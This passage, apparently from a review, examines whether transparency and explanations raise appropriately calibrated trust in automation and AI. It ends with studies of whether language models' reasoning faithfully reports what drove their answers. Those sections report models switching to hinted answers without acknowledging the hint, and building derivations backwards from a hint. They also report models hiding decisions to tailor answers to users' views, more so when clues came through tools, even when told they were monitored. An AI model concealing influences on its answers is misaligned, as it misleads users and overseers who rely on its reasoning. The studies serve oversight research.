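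In the transparent version, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds, and gave the aviator some control over how the system made decisions. The opaque version hid the panel. The researchers also varied whether the automation took over tasks by itself or only suggested that the aviator hand them over.

The panel had no reliable effect on trust (p = 0.098). The researchers measured trust by combining questionnaire answers with how much aviators used the automation and how long they spent watching the tasks it was doing. Aviators showed more trust when they could decide whether to hand over a task. But an aviator who has that choice can keep the tasks that worry her most, so she might watch the automated tasks less without trusting the automation more.

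Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload and that the opaque one gave aviators better comprehension and better anticipation of what would happen next. They recommend opaque displays by default for demanding flights. However, their own averages support only part of this conclusion. For the workload analysis, they reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would mean a heavier workload. With the scores turned back and averaged over both ways of handing over tasks, the results are as follows:

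| Measure | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, self-rated out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score | 65 | 67 |
| Comprehension questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipation questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Understanding of the system, self-rated out of 7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Aviators' comprehension was better with the opaque display. This difference matters for supervision because one of the comprehension questions was about which tasks the automation had been doing in the previous round. But the aviators multitasked more efficiently and anticipated events better with the transparent display, and they rated their workload about the same with both. Unless the table of averages contains an error, the experiment does not show that transparency made their work harder.

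The experiment with aviators is also a weak test of whether understanding raises trust, because the panel did not make them feel they understood the system any better. Knowing that their estimated workload had crossed a red line did not tell them how well the automation would answer the radio. With only 24 aviators, the experiment could easily have missed a rise in trust as small as the one among students.

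### Railway signallers at work

All of these people were using simulations. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied experienced railway signallers using automation on the job. The system set routes for trains, which signallers could also do by hand. The researchers watched signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes each, sorted their activities into five categories and compared those activities with the signallers' answers to a trust questionnaire.

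Signallers at very similar workstations behaved quite differently. Those who intervened more in the automation's work differed on some dimensions of trust from those who intervened less. Understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension, whereas laboratory researchers had usually found that reliability and competence mattered most.

This supports Lee and See's claim about understanding better than most of the experiments do, because these signallers had real trains to run and long experience of the system. But the correlation has several possible explanations. Signallers who understand the automation may come to trust it and leave it alone. Those who trust it may use it more and so learn how it behaves. A signaller might also say she understands the system because it seldom surprises her, even if she knows little about its algorithm. The study also didn't compare more and less transparent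 displays, so it can't show how changing the display would affect trust.

Another, simpler explanation for the contrast with laboratory work could be that signallers who work with the same system see much the same reliability. In an experiment, one group can be given an aid that is right 90% of the time and another group one that is right 60% of the time, and the first group will usually trust its aid more. Among signallers, reliability hardly varies, so it cannot explain much of the difference in their trust, however important it is. If half the signalling centres had installed a much less reliable version, reliability would probably have had the strongest link to trust there too.

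A researcher could separate these explanations by introducing a clearer display at some signalling centres before others and following the same signallers over time. If trust rose only after the display arrived, and rose most for the kinds of traffic the automation handled well, that would be good evidence that transparency had made trust more appropriate.

### Why do the reviews disagree?

Two meta-analyses from 2023 disagree on whether transparency improves performance, even though averaging the effects from many experiments should help when single experiments conflict. Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that it does, and Rajabiyazdi did not. Several choices that any reviewer has to make could explain the difference.

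One difficulty is deciding what to count as performance. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, transparency raised acceptance of good advice by five points and rejection of bad advice by one, so a reviewer would record a clear benefit on the first measure but none on the second. Results for decision time were also mixed, with the students becoming faster and the navigators slower.

Reviewers must also decide which kinds of automation to group together. Suppose transparency improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations for component controllers and not at all for automated agents. In a review of 15 experiments on controllers and five on agents, the average benefit would be 0.3. With the proportions reversed, it would be 0.1, which might not be distinguishable from zero. Skraaning and colleagues found that tests of the SAT model used inconsistent displays, which creates the same difficulty because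 reviewers may average the effects of displays that have little in common.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 articles, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) found signs that people perform better when automation proposes an action and explains why. They expected well-designed displays to help without adding to workload, but the effects varied with the task, the type of automation and the information shown.

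Unpublished studies with disappointing results could distort any of these reviews. Partly for this reason, Tatasciore and colleagues published their two disappointing experiments from 2025 and included both in their pooled estimate of accuracy, which would otherwise have overstated how much transparency helped.

Average trust is even harder to pool, because a good display should not always raise it. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an experiment on automated assistance, cites the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues as evidence that transparency helps people match their trust to a system's reliability. If so, trust could rise for reliable aids and fall for unreliable ones, and the two changes could cancel out in a pooled average.

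## Does explaining a machine-learning prediction raise trust, and does the trust go where it is deserved?

A machine-learning model learns rules from examples, and people often can't follow those rules. Designers can still explain its individual predictions. If a model estimates the price of a used car, the explanation might list the features that most raised or lowered the estimate, such as the car's age and mileage. It might instead show similar cars, or describe the smallest change that would have led to a different estimate.

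### How strong is the link between explanations and trust?

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract but weak in their results section. "Weak" is more accurate by the scale they cite, which uses the word for correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. A correlation of this size means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. The figure mostly describes older kinds of model, because generative AI was not their focus.

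The narrow interval applies only to the average. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results came from real differences between them rather than chance. Atf and Lewis's estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in most settings could be from about 0 to 0.4, so a designer who adds explanations to a system can't count on the average result.

A pooled correlation also can't show that explanations cause trust. People who already like a system may describe it as both clear and trustworthy, and trust may lead to understanding, as it might have for the railway signallers. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI, and about half of them were randomly chosen to see explanations. Trust in the AI's competence had a correlation of 0.77 with how transparent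 people thought it was, but only 0.10 with whether they had seen explanations, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Participants had noticed the explanations, because those who saw them rated the amount of explanatory information they received at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for those who didn't.

Studies of doctors have equally mixed results. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies that tested explanations on practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. The evidence is weak, since two studies had only 10 and 13 physicians, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse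 in all ten.

### Does it matter what an explanation contains?

If people trust a system more because they understand it better, the content of an explanation should matter. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) was an early test of this in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. It randomly varied what 103 students saw. Some saw only their final grade, some also read a short description of the adjustment, and some saw the description along with the grades their classmates had originally given them and how the algorithm had changed those grades.

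The students had graded their own essays too, so Kizilcec could tell who had expected a better grade. Their average trust in the grading system, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows:

| What students saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and description | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, description and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

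Among the disappointed students, trust was higher when they saw the description but lower again when they also saw the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that the description persuaded them the procedure was fair, while the extra numbers confused them or drew their attention back to the bad result. Across all students, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust.

This experiment is weak evidence for an ideal amount of transparency, though people often cite it as such. Kizilcec's tests compared disappointed students with the others at each level of information. The gap between them closed when they read the description, partly because disappointed students trusted the system more and partly because students who got the grade they expected trusted it about half a point less. Each average in the table comes from only about 17 students. One of the four questions behind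 the trust score was about how well students understood the grading, so a clear description could raise the score without making anyone more confident in the grade.

In a small laboratory study of a system that recommended meals, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people reported similar levels of trust whether they received real explanations or ones with no real content. This fits the idea that an explanation can reassure people just by being there.

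The format of an explanation may not matter much either. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people adjust settings on a simulated egg cooker, such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude, until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An AI recommended settings using Bayesian optimisation, a method that tries some settings, builds a model of which ones work, and uses it to choose what to try next. Participants cooked three eggs with only the recommendations, then three more with an explanation in one of three formats.

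| Format | Trust score without explanation | Trust score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| List of rules | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Sentences | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| All participants | 58.6 | 61.2 |

The average rise of 2.6 points was statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The differences between formats were not significant.

The rise could have other causes. Everyone cooked without explanations first, so they had more practice by the time they saw one. Chakraborty and colleagues used different eggs to limit learning, but people could still have become more comfortable with the task. The explanations also contained better advice. For an ostrich egg, the AI recommended a starting temperature of 32 degrees when the right answer was 34, and the explanation suggested a range of 32 to 34. Participants cooked 54% of their eggs perfectly with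 explanations, compared with 29% without them.

Participants had good reason to trust a system that had become more helpful, but they may have trusted it for its results rather than because they understood it. All the explanations were accurate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a misleading one less.

### Agreement can rise faster than accuracy

To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers have to measure how often users follow right advice and wrong advice separately. Suppose an aid answers 100 yes/no questions, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and makes the final decision, which is correct if she follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The table compares her decisions without explanations, with persuasive explanations, and with explanations that help her spot the aid's mistakes.

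| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Explanations that expose mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 64 | 74 | 74 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| Total answers followed | 74 | 91 | 77 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 77 | 91 |

With persuasive explanations, the operator agrees with the aid 17 more times, ten when it is right and seven when it is wrong, so she makes only three more correct decisions. She would have done better by accepting every answer, which would have given her 80 correct decisions. Explanations that expose mistakes barely change how often she agrees with the aid, but they raise her correct decisions to 91. A researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that the persuasive explanations worked better.

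Even the small gain from persuasive explanations depends on the aid's accuracy. The explanations make users more likely to follow right answers (92.5% of the time, up from 80%), but they increase the chance of following wrong answers much more (85%, up from 50%). If users behaved the same way with an aid that was right only half the time, the explanations would lower their accuracy from 65% to 54%. At these rates, explanations would help only if the aid was right more than about 74% of the time.

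Many older experiments used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised. In those experiments, anything that made people agree with the AI more could improve their decisions, whether or not they understood its reasons.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Of more than 1,500 participants, some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Further groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer to the law question.

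On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, much like the persuasive explanations in the example.

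The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its answer explained did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could get these reviews right by themselves, and suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, an explanation is less likely to mislead people who can already tell that the answer is wrong.

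Bansal and colleagues also showed people the argument for the AI's second choice, in one version only when the AI was less confident than usual. People then agreed less with the AI's doubtful answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One reason may be that most of the doubtful answers were still right. The AI was less confident about 25 reviews in each set, and it got 18 of those right. Someone who rejected these answers without knowing which were wrong would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

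Better explanations didn't solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases from the reviews by hand, and more people found these useful than the AI's highlights (53% compared with 38% for beer reviews), but their decisions were no better. For the law questions, a researcher wrote a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, so participants could not identify the right answer just by whether it came with a sensible argument.

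### The cost of checking an answer

People may follow wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

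The mazes were easy, medium or hard, depending on their size. In hard mazes, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the highlighted path. In easy and medium mazes, the path made little difference. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker. In an easy maze, the path saves little effort because people can quickly find the exit themselves.

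The explanation also had to be easy to use. In the second study, some participants received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. They followed more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and a further analysis found no difference between them and people who got no explanation. Both formats described the same path, so the effort needed to check it made the difference.

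The format mattered in the maze experiment because written directions made people search at length for a route they could otherwise have seen with a quick look. It didn't matter in the egg experiment, where people could use the recommended ranges for the egg cooker almost immediately, whether they read them in a sentence or a list of rules.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then went further and turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw these explanations never followed a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject wrong advice when the error is obvious. But few real systems could offer such help, because a system that can find where its own path crosses a wall could reject the path before showing it.

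In the fourth study, people also checked more carefully when a correct answer was worth more. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when paid 50 cents for each correct answer than when paid 1 cent. The larger gain from checking may explain this. Someone who always follows an AI that is right 80% of the time misses one answer in five. At 50 cents an answer, she loses an average of 10 cents per maze, so checking is worthwhile if she values the effort at less than that. At 1 cent an answer, checking could earn her only a fifth of a cent per maze.

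These studies are about reliance more than trust. The researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback during the main task. If they succeeded, the highlighted path helped people reject bad advice without changing their general opinion of the AI. In that case, a designer could improve people's decisions without raising their trust.

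The result is harder to apply to explanations that people can't check. Anyone can see whether a path through a maze is open or blocked, but a list of features that raised a car's estimated price doesn't prove that the estimate is right. Knowing that low mileage raised the estimate doesn't tell the buyer whether the car is worth more than $15,000. The arguments for the law questions were also hard to check, and only 2% of the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed said they had used the arguments to validate the AI's reasoning.

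### Complacency and automation bias

Explanations that are hard to check may still make people feel that they don't need to check them. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a machine too little and so miss its failures. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved route-planning problems with advice from an AI, and only some of them saw the reasons for each recommendation.

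People who saw reasons for the AI's predictions said they were less inclined to reduce their workload by leaving tasks to such systems, yet they behaved more complacently. People who expected the AI to perform well said they were more inclined to hand work over, but they did not behave more complacently. In both groups, people's stated inclinations again did not match their behavior, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading.

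Other research found that reasons can reduce complacency. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* describes a 2020 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people navigated a route while doing other tasks. They were least complacent when the system gave reasons for suggesting a change of route, and more complacent when it gave no reasons or when it gave information about how recent its data were. Greater transparency lowered their trust. They were also busier than the people in the route-planning study, which deliberately used an everyday task without a heavy workload. A busy person might use a short reason to decide when to look more closely, while someone with time to spare might accept it and stop looking. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

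Matschak and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Their model could classify car prices with 98% accuracy, but they altered some of its inputs so that only half of its recommendations in the experiment were right. Because the question was yes/no, this advice was no better than chance, and any increase in reliance on it was undeserved.

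After seeing the AI's answers for 12 cars, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times on average, and a right answer to a wrong one about once, so the advice left them slightly worse off. People who found the AI more transparent made more changes of both kinds.

Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the possible influences on the harmful changes. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both of these went with more harmful changes. In standardised units, the direct association between perceived transparency and harmful changes was −0.255, and the indirect association, through trust and responsibility, was +0.428. The total was +0.173,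 so people who found the AI more transparent tended to make more harmful changes overall.

These figures describe people who felt that the AI was transparent rather than people who received an explanation, and the experiment randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants rated the AI's transparency and competence after the task, so some may have rated it highly because they had already decided to follow it. Seeing an explanation correlated at only 0.04 with helpful changes and 0.11 with harmful ones, and both correlations could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows a plausible way for explanations to cause automation bias, but doesn't show that these explanations caused it.

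### Do people make better decisions?

If explanations increase the use of both good and bad advice, their average effect on decisions should be small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tested this by pooling experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between predefined answers. People who received an AI's advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but most of this benefit seems to come from the advice. People who also saw explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who received the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

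Suppose people working with an AI get 75% of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A gain of 0.09 standard deviations would raise that average to 75.9%.

The true benefit may be smaller still, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger benefits from explanations. Haag rated each study's risk by looking for problems such as poor reporting of how researchers assigned people to groups.

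| Risk of bias | Benefit of adding explanations, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

In the most reliable studies, the benefit was small enough that it could be due to chance. Haag also found no significant difference between the effects of three types of explanation: those that show which features influenced a prediction, those that show similar examples, and counterfactuals. Explanations of the same type can still differ in how well they work, because some are easy to check and others are not. In the maze studies, even two versions of the same path gave different results.

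An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they do some good and nearly as much harm. Haag pooled total accuracy, which can't distinguish between the two. A designer may as well remove explanations that people ignore. But if explanations help people when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong, as on the beer reviews and law questions, she could keep them for cases where the AI is most reliable and look for a better way to warn people about the rest.

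The average also gives every mistake the same weight. In the invented example, persuasive explanations led the user to follow ten more right answers and seven more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer did twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations would leave her worse off, even though she made more correct decisions.

Haag examined accuracy but not speed, confidence or trust. Explanations could still be worthwhile if they saved time, and some of Bansal and colleagues' participants said the highlighted words helped them read reviews faster. A person affected by a decision may also have a right to know the reasons for it, even if the explanation doesn't help the person who made the decision.

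### When an explanation should reduce trust

Cynthia Rudin and colleagues object to treating trust as the goal. On this view, an explanation that lowers trust in a bad model has succeeded. They favour interpretable models, which people can understand directly, over opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Atf and Lewis quote them as writing that interpretable models "could also engender distrust" and simply let users "discern whether to trust them".

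Bansal and colleagues mention an interpretable model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Medical experts who could see this pattern suspected that something was wrong, since asthma should make pneumonia more dangerous. A doctor who relied on the model might have sent high-risk patients home.

Rudin and colleagues' argument also implies that whether the pooled correlation of 0.196 is good news depends on how trustworthy the systems in those studies were. Even a weak positive link is good if the systems deserved more trust than people gave them, but a negative link might have been better if many of the systems were unreliable. Atf and Lewis did not divide the studies by trustworthiness, so we can't tell from their average which is closer to the truth.

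People do not always notice a flaw they are able to see. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting its most serious mistake. The medical experts had two advantages. They knew enough about pneumonia to recognise an implausible rule, and they were examining how the model worked in general instead of deciding one case. An operator who has to accept or reject a prediction in a few seconds may have neither advantage, even with the same information on her screen.

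## Can a language model's explanation show how the model works?

Lists of feature scores take some skill to read, whereas a language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences and answer questions about them. This looks like the transparency that Lee and See wanted, but the explanation helps an operator judge the model only if it is true.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. After "The ship turned to", a model might give 55% to "port", 35% to "starboard" and the remaining 10% to all other tokens. A program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model produces its explanations the same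 way as its answers, one token at a time, and nothing in this process guarantees that an explanation matches the calculation behind the answer.

A language model's arithmetic depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, wrote that large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, or even more than a trillion, and that even experts did not fully understand how such models work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, still describe that understanding as limited.

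Lee and See's first remedy was to simplify the algorithm. Researchers have trained language models with far fewer active connections, which makes their calculations easier to trace. But Barez and colleagues report that these models perform worse, and that one as capable as an ordinary model would have to be impractically large.

The other remedy was to show intermediate results. The ship's officer could use the track mode's estimate of the current because it was a single number, in knots, about water she could see. A language model's intermediate results are its activations, which have no units and mean nothing to most users. Even specialists find them hard to interpret, because a single activation may help represent many different things.

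A designer could instead describe the algorithm in general terms. Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents*, proposed telling users in non-technical terms how these agents' algorithms work and what data they were trained on. This would help users who mistake a language model for a search engine. But "it predicts the next token" describes good and bad language models alike, so an operator can't use that description to know when hers will fail.

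### Three kinds of explanation tool

Designers have therefore turned to tools that produce explanations in words. These tools do three jobs, which we call self-explanation, score narration and activation description.

In self-explanation, a model states why it gave its answer. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", alongside other parts that did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description left out the lookup table.

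In score narration, a language model puts another model's feature scores into words. Suppose a model prices an old used car with high mileage at $10,000, and adds $3,000 only if a car is both nearly new and low in mileage. For a car that is both, a common scoring method splits the $3,000 equally, so age and mileage score $1,500 each. The language model writes, "The low mileage added $1,500, and so did the car's age." This reports the scores accurately. But after reading it, a seller with an old, low-mileage car would expect an estimate of $11,500, and the model would give $10,000.

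In activation description, a language model describes the activations inside another model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built such a tool at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

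### Two algorithms to understand

Lee and See expected operators to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of achieving the operators' goals. An explanation tool is also automation, so their claim applies to both the model and the tool that explains it. For the car seller, this raises four questions.

| | Can she understand how it works? | Is it capable? |
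|---|---|---|
| The pricing model | Does she know that the $3,000 depends on age and mileage together? | Are its estimates close to real prices? |
| The tool that explains it | Does she know that the tool splits a joint effect equally? | Do its explanations help her predict other estimates? |

She understood every word of the explanation, but it answered none of these questions.

Self-explanation makes it easy to confuse the two algorithms, because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation. A user who has seen the model add correctly may assume that it also describes its method correctly, but Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method partly wrong even though it got the sum right. The problem with activation description is different, because the tool is as hard to understand as the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their tool from two language models that began as copies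 of the one they wanted to explain.

Specialists can misjudge explanation tools too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used two tools that show how features affect a model's predictions. The data scientists overtrusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what their charts showed.

More recent evidence suggests that researchers make a similar mistake with language models. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on this text being a true account of the model's calculation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort the papers and did extra checks by hand in medicine and other high-stakes fields.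 Their count doesn't show how often the assumption was wrong.

### Testing for faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the output. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include all the causally important factors and to describe correctly how they worked together. It doesn't have to list every calculation.

Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Then the question is changed to include a false sum, 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. If the model changes its answer to 32 cm without mentioning that sum, its explanation leaves out the reason for the change.

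Researchers can run this kind of test without looking inside the model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first put multiple-choice questions to each model without a hint. He then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. He kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The score is then:

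faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. They ordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers in detail without mentioning the order of the options.

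In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Unfaithful reasoning, which did not acknowledge the hint, tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but a trace of its internal calculation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

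### Results from 2026

Young ran the test on 12 models whose parameters are public. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
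|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was correct | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than the ones from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader definition, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The judging method alone can change the result greatly. When Young judged the same cases with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B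 rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Many users see only a model's final answer, not the reasoning before it. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the reasoning and the answers for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers.

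These figures may overstate the difference. The search terms included common words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear by chance in reasoning thousands of tokens long. The models were also told to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have omitted the hint because they gave hardly any reasons. Still, an operator who reads only the final answer will probably miss influences she could have found in the reasoning.

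Documents that a model reads while it works can also influence its answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clue showed the user's politics. Each clue either stated or implied the preference, and came either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the model had looked up the user's emails. The researchers checked whether the models' reasoning contained a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

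When answers matched the user's preference, all 15 models stated a decision to follow it less often if the clue came through a tool than if it came in a user message. They also stated it less often if they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

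Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, in which case the model had no decision to report. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without any clue. Chance also can't easily explain why the model stated its decision less often when the same text came through a tool.

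### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test counts an explanation as unfaithful when it may only be incomplete. No short text can list everything that influenced a calculation with billions of parts. An explanation might leave out the hint but still describe reasoning that helped produce the answer.

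To test this, they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the model then gave a different answer, the reasoning must have contributed to the original one. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. They also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the two others. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden in the question's data or in a pattern of black squares.

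These results show that reasoning can matter even when it leaves something out. But a user normally reads only one explanation. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would mention him 89% of the time, while a single explanation would leave him out 87% of the time. If the missing fact would have changed the user's decision, it makes little difference to the user whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete.

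The hint test can also make an explanation look more accurate than it is, because it covers only the influence that the researcher inserted. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still misreport everything else, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Scoring descriptions of activations

Researchers can't use a hint in quite the same way to score a description of activations, because nobody knows in advance what the right description is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead test whether a second language model can rebuild the original activations from the description alone. They train the two models together, rewarding the first for descriptions that the second can use. The score is:

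score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error from always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 30, the score is 0.7. A perfect copy scores 1. The evaluated tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score shows that the description contains information about the activations, but not that its claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a text about a historical dynasty. The tool's description may include the false claim that the text mentions a particular king of that dynasty. The king's name could still help the second model rebuild the activations, because it indicates the right dynasty. For this reason, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score measures whether a description identifies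 an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. That tool's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the tool could rebuild activations from its descriptions, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers that read the activations directly were better than the descriptions at sorting activations into categories.

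The rebuilding score can even rise while the descriptions become less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained such tools on a small model, Qwen3-8B, for 500 rounds. The descriptions improved on every test in the first 100 rounds. After that, the rebuilding score kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which technique the model had used on a maths problem and which period a book came from. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the tools dropped this information in favour of details that helped more with rebuilding.

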